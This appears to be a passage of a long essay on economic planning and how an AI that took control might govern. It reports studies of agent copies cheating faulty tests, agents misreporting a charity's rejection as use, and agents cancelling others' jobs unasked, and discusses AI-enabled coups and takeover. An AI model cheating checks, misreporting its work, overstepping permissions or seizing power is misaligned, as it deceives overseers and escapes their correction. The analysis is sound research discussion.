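Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela go further than Hayek's point about scattered facts. In *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), they argue that the knowledge a planner needs arises only when people trade property they own, so no computer could collect it in advance. Someone looking for a flat, for instance, may not know how much a balcony is worth to them until they have to choose between a balcony and a shorter commute.

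An AI planner could run experiments to get around part of this problem. It could offer a new kind of flat at a different rent in each of ten towns and see who took one. To learn anything, it would have to give people money and let them spend it as they liked. This would recreate a market for consumer goods, but the planner could still own the factories and decide what to build.

Deciding which new ideas to fund is harder, and several independent investors have an advantage over a single planner. Suppose each investor rejects 30 per cent of good ideas. If an inventor can go to five investors who judge independently, the chance that all five reject a good idea is 0.24 per cent (0.3⁵). A planner no better than one investor would reject 30 per cent of good ideas.

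The five investors also fund more bad ideas. If each accepts 10 per cent of bad ideas, about 41 per cent will get funding from at least one of the five. An AI that misjudged only 1 per cent of good ideas and of bad ones would miss slightly more good ideas than the investors but fund far fewer bad ones. Greater intelligence can therefore make up for having only one judge, if the AI is good enough at judging things that have never existed.

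A thousand copies of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would not provide a thousand independent judgments. A dominant actor could improve its chances of finding good ideas by training several different systems and giving each its own budget. But the systems might then compete for money, and the actor may have wanted to avoid that kind of internal competition.

### Correcting one externality

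An actor that only wants to correct an externality needs to know far less than one that plans a whole economy. Even Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices don't deal with factory smoke and that governments need another way to regulate it.

Shalizi notes that a plan for the whole economy could include a limit on pollution, and that computing the plan would show how much more the economy could produce if the limit were slightly looser. But an actor can set the limit without planning the economy. If it issues a fixed number of pollution permits and lets factories trade them, the price of a permit will show roughly what it costs to cut pollution a little further.

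The economist Martin Weitzman compared such caps with taxes in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). With a tax, the actor sets what factories pay for each tonne of smoke but can't be sure how much they will cut, while with a cap it knows how much they will cut but not what this will cost. If the actor knew the factories' costs exactly, it could get the same result either way, but when it doesn't, one may be much better than the other.

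Suppose every tonne of smoke does £100 of harm. The cost of cutting a tonne starts at either £0 or £40, with equal probability, and rises by £2 for each tonne already cut. Only the factories know the starting cost. Under a tax of £100 a tonne, they will cut 50 tonnes if it is £0 and 30 if it is £40. Both are the right amount, because the factories stop when cutting another tonne would cost more than the £100 of harm it prevents.

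A cap has to be the same in both cases. If the actor requires a cut of 40 tonnes, the cut is ten tonnes too small when cutting is cheap and ten tonnes too large when it is expensive. Each error wastes £100 compared with the tax.

The cap does better if the harm rises steeply with the amount of smoke. Suppose that after a cut of 40 tonnes, cutting the next tonne prevents £100 of harm, and that this figure falls by £6 with each further tonne. The ideal cut is now 42.5 tonnes if cutting is cheap and 37.5 if it is expensive. The cap of 40 is close to both and wastes only £25 either way. The tax still leads to cuts of 50 or 30 tonnes and wastes £225 either way.

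In Weitzman's basic model, the tax is better if the cost of cutting rises faster than the benefit falls, and the cap is better if the reverse is true. For something like a dangerous pathogen, where a single release could be a disaster, the best cap may be zero. The actor can choose between the two using rough estimates of how steeply harm and costs change, without knowing which factory can cut most cheaply, or how.

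Small mistakes also cost fairly little. In the example with constant harm, an actor that set the tax at £120 instead of £100 would lose £100 of the possible gain, which was £2,500 if cutting was cheap and £900 if it was expensive.

Even so, the actor has to measure how much each factory pollutes and decide how much weight to give to harms like illness, which have no market price. Advanced AI could help a great deal with the measurements, for instance by comparing air quality with hospital records. The actor would also have to watch for side effects. If a tax on coal smoke led factories to burn something worse, the actor would need to tax that too.

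## Would those who carry out the orders obey?

An actor that had worked out the right tax on smoke would still need people to inspect the chimneys and collect the money. If the inspectors took bribes, the factories would keep polluting. Soviet managers evaded orders even though their government could imprison them.

Small failures compound when an order passes through many hands. If six levels of officials stand between a ruler and a factory, and each carries out 90 per cent of the instructions it receives, only about 53 per cent of the original order takes effect (0.9⁶). Advanced AI might shorten this chain or replace the people in it with machines.

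### Fear and flattery

A ruler who punishes critics soon stops hearing criticism. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2001) describes the result, which he called the dictator's dilemma, as every dictator's insecurity about how much support he really has. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012), a chapter from his book on dictatorship, gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests. Nero had no way to know whether people admired his playing or only feared him.

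*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) recounts a mistake by the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu. In December 1989, he walked out on a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that his own officials had assembled. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

Gehlbach and colleagues model how much a ruler can learn from displays of support. Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular. A popular ruler always gets cheers, but an unpopular one may also get them from people who are afraid. If an unpopular ruler gets cheers 10 per cent of the time, a ruler who hears them can be 87 per cent sure he is popular (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1)). If fear raises that 10 per cent to 90, he can be only 43 per cent sure, so he has learned almost nothing from the cheers.

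Wintrobe concluded that the more power a dictator has, the more he has to fear. Gehlbach and colleagues disagree, because the police who frighten people into silence also make it easier to stop a revolt. In their model, a very repressive ruler calls out the security forces whether or not there is a threat, and stays in power. A moderately repressive ruler may be in more danger, because he may hold the security forces back, betting that public displays of support are sincere, while his opponents bet that they aren't.

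An actor with cheap automated police could therefore be secure without knowing what anyone thought of it. But it would still need honest reports to correct its mistakes. If a tax on coal led people to burn something more poisonous, and they were too frightened to say so, the actor might go on believing the tax had worked. Surveillance could reveal some of this, though people who know a machine reads their messages may start to flatter the actor in those messages too.

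### Paying supporters

A ruler can't stay in power through fear alone, because other people have to carry out the threats. According to a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, every ruler depends on a "winning coalition", the group whose support keeps the ruler in office. *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2000) distinguishes this group from the "selectorate", everyone who has some chance of joining it. A talk on the theory, Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, explains that leaders have to give their coalition just enough that its members would not do better under a rival.

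The size of the coalition affects how the ruler spends money. Suppose a ruler can spend £100 million on cleaner air, worth £30 to each of 10 million people, or divide the money among supporters. With 1,000 supporters, each would get £100,000 and would much prefer the money. With 5 million supporters, each would get only £20 and would prefer the clean air. A ruler with few supporters may leave an externality alone even when the benefit of correcting it would be three times the cost.

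Supporters also have more influence if they are hard to replace. A ruler who can recruit a small coalition from a large population can pay each member less, because members who complain may be replaced. But if the country's only competent generals own its coal mines, the ruler may not dare to tax coal.

The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its proponents believed. Their 2003 book reported that larger coalitions went with higher government spending, even after allowing for how democratic each country was. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2006) found that the book's method of allowing for democracy had the same effect on this estimate as leaving democracy out. When Clarke and Stone put democracy back in, larger coalitions went with lower spending, and most of the book's other important results disappeared. Coalition size may therefore explain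 little that democracy doesn't. A ruler still needs soldiers and officials, though, and they can change sides.

### Replacing supporters with machines

Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could free a ruler from this dependence, because automated soldiers and officials might simply follow orders.

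Davidson and colleagues worry about three developments. Leaders could build AI workforces that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that an army or government later adopts. And a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself, which would give it better plans, weapons and cyberattacks than anyone who tried to stop it.

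Machines could greatly reduce what a ruler has to pay for loyalty. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 officers, each of whom would be £50,000 a year better off under a rival. Matching the rival's offer would cost £500 million a year. If machines replaced the officers and the ruler needed only 20 engineers to run them, they could pay each engineer an extra £1 million a year, or £20 million in total. But each engineer would have far more power than an officer did, since a single engineer might be able to switch off the army.

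A ruler could also have machines maintain the other machines and so depend on nobody, but then nobody would be left to warn the ruler if the machines stopped obeying. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to hand that power over, and an AI army with a secret loyalty could obey whoever trained it instead. Davidson and colleagues suggest checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and training them to refuse to help with coups, though a dominant actor would probably want only the checks.

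Automated officials would also have less reason to flatter a ruler, since they have no careers to protect, but they can still send false reports. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) from several companies work together on shared goals. When the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualified for benefits, Heifer International sent a polite rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people.

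No one had threatened these agents. They kept only summaries of their earlier work, and uncertainty got lost as they summarised the summaries. The Village is not a controlled experiment, and better memory might prevent mistakes like this one. But a ruler who replaced frightened officials with such agents would still have to check what they reported.

### A company staffed by copies

Much of the trouble so far arises because subordinates have their own aims. The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued that AI could nearly eliminate this problem. Companies benefit from size, but as they grow, they spend more effort on monitoring staff, settling disputes and getting people to share what they know. If all the workers were copies of one AI that was trying to do what the company's head wanted, they could get the truth by asking each other.

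Suppose each worker adds 100 to a company's income, but each pair of workers loses 1 through conflict and misunderstanding. The tenth worker forms nine new pairs and so adds 91, while the hundredth forms 99 and adds only 1. The company stops growing at about 100 workers. If the loss per pair fell to zero, the company could grow without limit.

Dai adds that monopolies in different industries could gain by merging. Suppose one company makes all the steel and another uses it to make all the cars. Each car takes one unit of steel, there are no other costs, and the price of a car is 100 minus the number sold. If each company sets its price to maximize its own profit, the steel maker charges 50 per unit, and the car maker sells 25 cars at 75. Together they earn 1,875. A single owner would supply the steel at its cost of zero, sell 50 cars at 50 and earn 2,500. Human managers paid according to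 their own division's profit often resist supplying other divisions at cost, but copies with no interest in their division's profit would not.

On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why one AI should not run everything. A country that put its whole economy under one AI might then outcompete those that didn't. If so, central control could help a state win a race against other states, as well as being something the winner could impose afterwards.

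The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but replied that shared aims remove only some of the difficulties of coordination. At the large companies where he had worked, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining such a plan could take a great deal of effort even if every worker wanted it to succeed.

In the example above, suppose conflicting aims cause nine-tenths of the loss per pair and the difficulty of explaining things causes the rest. Perfectly loyal copies would cut the loss from 1 to 0.1, so the company could grow to about 1,000 workers instead of 100, but its size would still be limited.

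Dai answered that the copies would not all need to understand the plan. Each division could run like a separate company, while the head looked for occasional gains from coordinating them. Shah objected that the company would learn less about which divisions were inefficient, because they would no longer face outside rivals. Dai thought separate accounts for each division could provide much of that information. This arrangement would resemble a market with a single owner, who would need to base rewards on the company's total profit to keep the divisions from competing with each other.

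### When copies learn to cheat

The argument depends on copies of an AI pursuing the same goal. Copies of a language model start with identical weights, but they soon receive different instructions and information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that these differences were enough to make copies break a rule they usually followed.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that passed the test without solving the problem, and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated anyway.

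In one experiment, teams of agents shared a record of their earlier submissions, and a program labelled those that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before a cheat had been accepted, but afterwards 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning.

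The agents had not necessarily acquired an aim of their own. In their written reasoning, they often cited the acceptance of the cheat as a reason to copy it, as a new employee might copy a shortcut that the boss seemed to allow. Some may have simply copied the only code that worked. The owner who wrote the rule gets bad code either way, but an agent that has misunderstood the rules is easier to correct than one that wants to break them.

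An owner of AI copies can also respond to cheating by restarting them, a remedy no human employer has. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Restarting therefore removed most of the effect, though the copies would also lose any useful experience they had not written down.

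The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. So copying cheats isn't inevitable even now, and a far more capable system might be more reliable. But many more copies of it might also be running. If each cheated only once in 10,000 tasks, a million copies doing one task each would produce about 100 cheats for the others to see.

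### Dividing the work and the responsibility

Copies can also fail as a group even when none of them breaks a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. It repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models.

One task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how many patients to miss in order to save money. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

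Teams generally made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With the next two most capable models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, the gap was about 35 points, and with the two weakest it was 5 points or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data or to fix it if they found that it missed sepsis cases. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

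Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Teams did better when one programmer was in charge of safety and could change anyone's code, and when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these measures brought the teams close to or above the level of single agents. Neither required changing the agents' aims, which supports Shah's view that dividing up a large plan is hard even for loyal workers.

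It isn't clear whether more capable models will do better. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, about 3 points, on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A far more capable system might notice these problems and reorganise itself, but it might also take on far larger tasks, with more gaps between the parts.

### Copies with different employers

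A dominant actor might give its copies different jobs, such as putting one in charge of each ministry. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something similar by comparing one agent that served a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings where people had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget.

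In the computing budget scenario, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the budget was too small to run them all. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent.

Many agents did nothing rather than fight over the budget, especially in large groups. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The OpenAI and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, but Opus 5 never did.

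In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One person in each group made a special request, which was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order. But in a third to a half of cases, the agent ordered before reading it. With Opus 5, blocking orders until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed attempts, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 per cent.

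Talking also used a lot of computing power. A single run through 74 of the scenarios, with teams of at most 52 Opus 5 agents, took about 3.4 billion tokens (word fragments), or about 46 million per scenario.

These agents had different users to satisfy, so the experiment does not test copies with a shared goal. It does suggest that an actor could create internal competition just by giving each copy its own client. Paliskara and colleagues got much better results by adding a team leader or clearer instructions. In the clinic, agents ordered to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers told them did better than a single agent without those orders. A dominant actor could easily give such orders if it knew which ones were needed.

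### The trouble with thinking alike

Sharing a goal can make coordination harder if the copies also reason the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, A and B. The group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B, but only six jobs if all nine chose A.

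The agents left some capacity unused in all five models tested. Giving every agent in a group the same random number helped less than giving each a different one, because different numbers led them to choose differently. If each had chosen independently with the best possible odds, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

Drivers have a similar problem when they all hear the same traffic warning. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that AI agents tended to respond the same way, leaving the better road underused, while people's habits varied more. In groups with many AI agents, the agents had longer trips than the people did, averaging 80 minutes against 44 in one case.

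A dominant actor could fix this by assigning each copy a road. It could also tell the copies to choose at random, and it would not need to watch any of them. Either fix is much easier than stopping a race, because no copy gains by disobeying. In the payoff table for A and B, by contrast, each state would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back.

### Distance

Even perfectly loyal copies can't ask the centre about everything, because no signal travels faster than light. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along its surface, and 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A question and its answer take twice as long.

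These delays matter more to a fast mind. For an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person, waiting 134 milliseconds for a reply from the other side of the Earth would be like a person waiting more than two minutes, and waiting 44 minutes for a reply from Mars would be like waiting a month. An AI on Mars would have to deal with a burst pipe or a cyberattack by itself.

Copies that act locally can still share the same aims. Suppose copies on Earth and Mars both want to rescue a damaged ship, and each could send the only fuel it has. If both send it, they waste half. If each waits for the other, the ship is lost. They can avoid both outcomes by agreeing beforehand that the copy on the nearer planet will send its fuel. Since both want the same result, neither has a reason to break the agreement.

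Copies would have less reason to obey if each earned resources according to its own planet's output. The copy on Mars might then keep its fuel and claim that it had none, and the centre would need inspectors and penalties to make it cooperate. Distance makes enforcement harder, because the copy could act for up to 22 minutes before the centre knew about it, and an order to stop could take another 22 to arrive.

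A 44-minute delay would make little difference to an arms race that took years, but it could matter a great deal in a cyberattack that took seconds. The centre could station loyal guards on Mars with permission to act on their own, but they would need to recognise an attack without asking the centre.

The centre also has to decide how much these distant copies may learn. It could lock their instructions and have each copy shut down if it found an error. Such copies would be predictable but poor at handling anything their designers didn't foresee. Copies that could rewrite their own methods would cope better with surprises, but their aims might change over very long periods.

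## How could an advanced AI govern after taking control?

An AI with perfectly loyal copies would still have to decide what they should do. It could run every factory itself, or do little more than stop its subjects from building weapons. An AI that acts for people would base that choice partly on what was good for them, while one with other aims would consider people only where they helped or hindered those aims. Either AI would start with an economy that people built and still run.

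### What it would still need from people

An AI in control would need electricity and chips, and at first people would do much of the physical work of supplying them, such as repairing power lines. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026, she thought AI would more likely than not reach that point within ten years.

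In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate that forecast. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his middle guess is 50 years. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

Lee argues that robots may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person nearby for the rest, so if a metal comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Chip factories also depend on unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks restarting production might take decades if everyone in the industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

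Robots may be cheap compared with wages. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. Lee worries about breakdowns, and a robot that wore out after a week would have saved only about $5,000 in wages, far less than its price.

It would also take time to build enough robots. *The industrial explosion* estimates that once AI does all the thinking, robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become 10 million in ten years and 100 million in a little over thirteen.

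Until then, people might be more useful to the AI than they had ever been to an employer. The same work, *The industrial explosion*, suggests that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Individual workers would produce twice as much, better-run organisations would triple that, and there would be twice as many manual workers. (The product is 12, but the estimates are rough.)

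This dependence would limit what the AI could do. It could not let smoke kill its miners, or close the coal plants that powered its chips before it had a replacement. Workers could also strike, but strikes work best when the strikers are hard to replace, and an AI that could talk anyone through a repair over an earpiece might replace them easily. Lee hopes people would refuse to live like that.

The AI would probably need existing governments too. The Allied occupation of Japan after 1945 gave most of its orders through the Japanese government, partly because few of the occupiers spoke Japanese. An AI would have no trouble with the language, but it would still save effort by using officials who already collected taxes and inspected factories. It would face the delegation problem until machines could do the officials' jobs.

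*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines how human elites might act if this kind of dependence ended. Throughout history, owners have needed workers. If AI and robots could do the work, owners would have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

The same reasoning applies to an AI ruler that doesn't care about people. It might treat them well while it needed them, but any promise to continue afterward would face the same commitment problem as a monopolist's promise. An AI that acted on people's behalf would keep looking after them once it no longer needed them, though they would have one less way to make it change course.

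### Five forms of rule

The AI could combine these forms or move from one to another. The table shows how each would handle an arms race and pollution.

| Form of rule | Weapons | Pollution | What people still compete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal enforcer | Bans them | Leaves it to its subjects | Almost everything else |
| Full planner | Orders none | Sets limits for each factory | The planner's favour |
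| Markets under taxes and bans | Bans them | Taxes it | Customers and profits |
| Federation | Disarms and protects members | Taxes what crosses borders | Residents and investment |
| Replacement | Leaves people no means to build them | Limits its own if it has a reason to | Status and any land they keep |

### A few rules or a full plan

A minimal enforcer would maintain a few background conditions, such as security, and leave the rest to its subjects. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be rigid or inclined to micromanage and expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies can be.

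Suppose the AI bans the weapon that A and B are racing to build. To enforce the ban, it has to know who is building weapons, but not what anyone wants to buy. It relies mainly on its inspectors, who could be copies of itself, and it can end the race if they detect enough violations.

Even this may take a lot of surveillance, because the same laboratory might be able to make a vaccine or a pathogen. States could also prepare for the ban to end. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force after the First World War, but German airlines and gliding clubs kept training pilots. If A and B doubted that the enforcer would last, they might race to build civilian factories they could quickly convert to military use.

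Pollution would continue under a minimal enforcer, because a household that burns wood doesn't threaten anyone's security. Companies would still neglect product safety to beat each other to market. The enforcer could add rules about smoke and product safety, but each one would make it less minimal.

An AI that planned the whole economy would decide what every factory made. It could end the arms race between A and B by never ordering the weapons, and neither side would have a budget of its own to buy them.

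An AI that governed by central planning would need far more knowledge than one that governed in other ways, and it would face all the difficulties in gathering it that Hayek and others described. To decide which households may burn wood, for example, it would have to know how much each one saves by burning wood and how much harm this does, and every household has a reason to exaggerate its savings. The AI would also rely on everyone who reported facts or carried out instructions, at least until machines did both.

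If the planner acted for people, it would weigh the illnesses a factory caused against the value of what the factory produced. A planner with other aims might accurately predict that the factory would poison a valley and build it anyway, provided it didn't need the people who lived there.

### Markets under taxes and bans

The AI could instead leave production to markets while banning weapons and taxing pollution. It would have to detect weapons and measure harm, but it could rely on companies to find the cheapest ways to cut pollution. Commercial races would continue, as would any harm the AI failed to tax.

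Taxing every externality correctly would not guarantee a good result for most people. Economists have proved that an ideal market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off, but this can be true even when one person owns nearly everything and billions are poor. An AI that acted in people's interests would probably have to redistribute income as well.

Many of the buyers and sellers might be AI agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses the institutions this economy would need, starting with a way to identify each agent. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to tax people. Today companies have to register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system, so a court might be unable to establish which of a thousand identical agents had dumped waste in a river.

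One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for the agent's actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control. An owner who told an agent to make $1 million may not have foreseen the dumping.

Alternatively, an agent could be a legal person, like a company, with its own assets that a court could seize. Suppose an agent with £1,000 can save £5,000 by dumping waste that does £100,000 of harm. If it has already passed the £5,000 to its owner, the court can take only £1,000, so the dumping is still profitable. The ruler could require agents to hold more money or buy insurance before handling anything dangerous. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of licensing agents in fields such as finance and critical infrastructure.

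AI agents that shop for people could also make prices less informative, because prices would reflect what the agents choose, which may not be what people want. Hadfield and Koh point out that the agents' mistakes do little damage if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 10,000 agents are each equally likely to overvalue or undervalue a coat by £10. Their average error will typically be about 10p. If they are copies that all overvalue it by £10, their average error is £10.

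Keeping markets competitive might also take constant work. Independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. AI could make large companies easier to run. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms spanning many industries. A ruler that wanted to learn from competition might have to keep breaking up the firms that came to dominate.

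### Would anyone still own anything?

If one AI controlled everything, people would arguably own property only for as long as it allowed. It could redistribute every mine and share, so a fortune made before it took control might be worth nothing afterwards.

States already have some power to redirect an economy. In 1933 the US government ordered people to hand over most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and early the next year it raised the official price to $35. But the government had to face voters and needed people to work and invest, two constraints that an AI might not have.

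An AI that had taken control could still have reasons to leave property alone. Suppose a farm produces 100 units a year and the AI takes 30 in tax. If the AI's own machines could get only 20 from the same land, even an AI that cared nothing for the farmer would gain more by taxing the farm than by seizing it. Once its machines could get 60, it would gain more by seizing the land, although total output would fall from 100 to 60.

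An AI that acted for people would also count the 70 that the farmer keeps, so it would not seize the farm to get 60. If its machines could get 150 from the land, it could take the land, pay the farmer 70 a year and still have 80 for other people.

The AI might also want to keep prices for the information they contain. But it could create prices without letting any person own anything, by giving its copies budgets and having them bid for resources such as steel. The bids would show which of its projects needed the steel most, though not how much people wanted goods such as coats. An AI that didn't act for people would have no use for information about what they wanted once it no longer needed their work.

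The claim about property correctly describes what an AI in control could do, but it might leave most property alone for a long time. Owners would be safest if the AI cared about them, or while they produced more for it than its machines could.

### A federation under one guarantor

In a federation, self-governing societies would make most of their own laws, and the AI would guarantee their borders. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would restore some of the outside pressure it otherwise lacks.

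The guarantor would rely on local governments for most things. It would need to know what crossed their borders and whether any of them was arming. If A and B were members, it could disarm both and defend either from attack.

The guarantor might even get A and B to hold back without a penalty. Hadfield and Koh mention work by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's code. Suppose A and B each hand the decision about weapons to a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise races. Both hold back, and each gets 3. Neither gains by switching, because if A uses any other program, B's program detects the difference and races, so A gets at most 2. The guarantor would have to check that these programs actually controlled the weapons, since A could show B one program while its army followed another.

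Local governments could handle pollution that stayed local. But suppose each wood stove does £100 of harm a year, £60 of it in a neighbouring society. A government that counted only harm to its own residents would set the tax at £40, and a household that saved £50 a year by burning wood would keep doing so. The guarantor could add the missing £60. American power companies created a similar problem in the 1970s, when they built tall chimneys that cleared the air nearby but sent sulphur dioxide into other states. In 1990 Congress passed a national cap on these emissions.

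Members of the federation would still compete for residents and investment, perhaps by cutting taxes or safety rules. Some might mistreat their own people, and the guarantor would have to decide when to intervene. An AI that didn't act on people's behalf might use a federation to govern them with few resources, but it would have little reason to keep the federation once it no longer needed their work.

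### Replacing the human economy

The AI could also build its own mines, factories and power stations and stop using the human economy. It would need to know a great deal of engineering, but it would not need to know what people wanted unless it was acting for them. Once its machines could repair and replace themselves, it would no longer depend on anyone.

The arms race between A and B would end if the AI controlled the materials and energy they needed for weapons. Companies would stop competing to supply the economy if it no longer bought from them. People might still compete for status or for whatever land the AI left them.

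Pollution could get much worse. Planned Obsolescence says a self-sufficient AI population might have to adapt to heating and pollution from its own industry, among other things. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If the AI's industry reached that level and then doubled every year, it would use about 20,000 terawatts after ten years. Nearly all of that would end up as heat, equal to about a sixth of what the Earth absorbs from the sun.

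That much heat would be disastrous for people, so an AI that acted in their interest would stop growing on Earth long before then. With no rivals, it could stop without being overtaken. An AI with other aims might also slow down to protect its equipment, but machines can work in conditions that would kill people. It could filter the air inside its chip factories and leave the air outside dirty.

An AI that acted on people's behalf might still replace their labor and support them from its own output. They could live very well but would depend on it completely. If it misunderstood what they wanted, they could complain but could no longer slow it down by going on strike.

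### Who should govern the project?

If the AI obeyed the board of the project that built it, how it governed would depend heavily on who sat on the board. Forethought offers tentative proposals for a project that might become a world government. It argues only that the chance of becoming one makes these proposals more attractive, not that they are best overall.

Forethought prefers a project led by governments to a private one, because company boards are not designed to control political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator. Forethought also prefers several governments to one, because the others could oppose one that became authoritarian.

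Forethought thinks those governments should be democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or by the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project. Forethought also doubts that the United States would give up enough power to make a global democracy feasible.

Forethought's most debatable argument compares how many people different coalitions would represent. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people increases the number represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. But a coalition of several hundred million would still leave out more than 7 billion people, including those in many of the countries it might want to disarm. Forethought recognises that excluded countries might take drastic action,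 so it recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty.

Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, which would remove the incentive to create digital citizens to gain votes. Suppose instead that every citizen had a vote and two countries started with 100 million citizens each. If one country doubled its population every month by creating digital citizens, it would have 94 per cent of the votes after four months. Fixed shares could become very unfair, though, if populations really did diverge. Forethought would give larger countries more votes, since equal votes per country would give people in each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of Americans.

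The arrangement would also be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. According to another Forethought essay, the bad record of past attempts is a reason not to fix an ideal society in advance. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, started with interim rules in 1964 and replaced them in 1973, when the United States lost its majority of the votes. But other countries could have launched their own satellites if the United States had refused. Nobody could start a rival to a project that had already banned rivals, so its members would have less reason to give up power on time.

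### Judging a ruler that nobody can follow

Votes are of limited use if the voters can't tell what the AI is doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government take for granted that rulers and subjects have roughly similar minds. Rost then considers a superintelligent AI with a limited job, such as checking that states obey a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the AI, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that it is at least trying to do its job, and asks whether it meets six conditions:

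- **Legitimacy:** It can justify its power in terms that citizens can assess.
- **Accountability:** It has to explain its decisions, and someone can punish it for bad ones.
- **Corrigibility:** People can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** People can effectively contest its decisions, so they don't depend on its goodwill.
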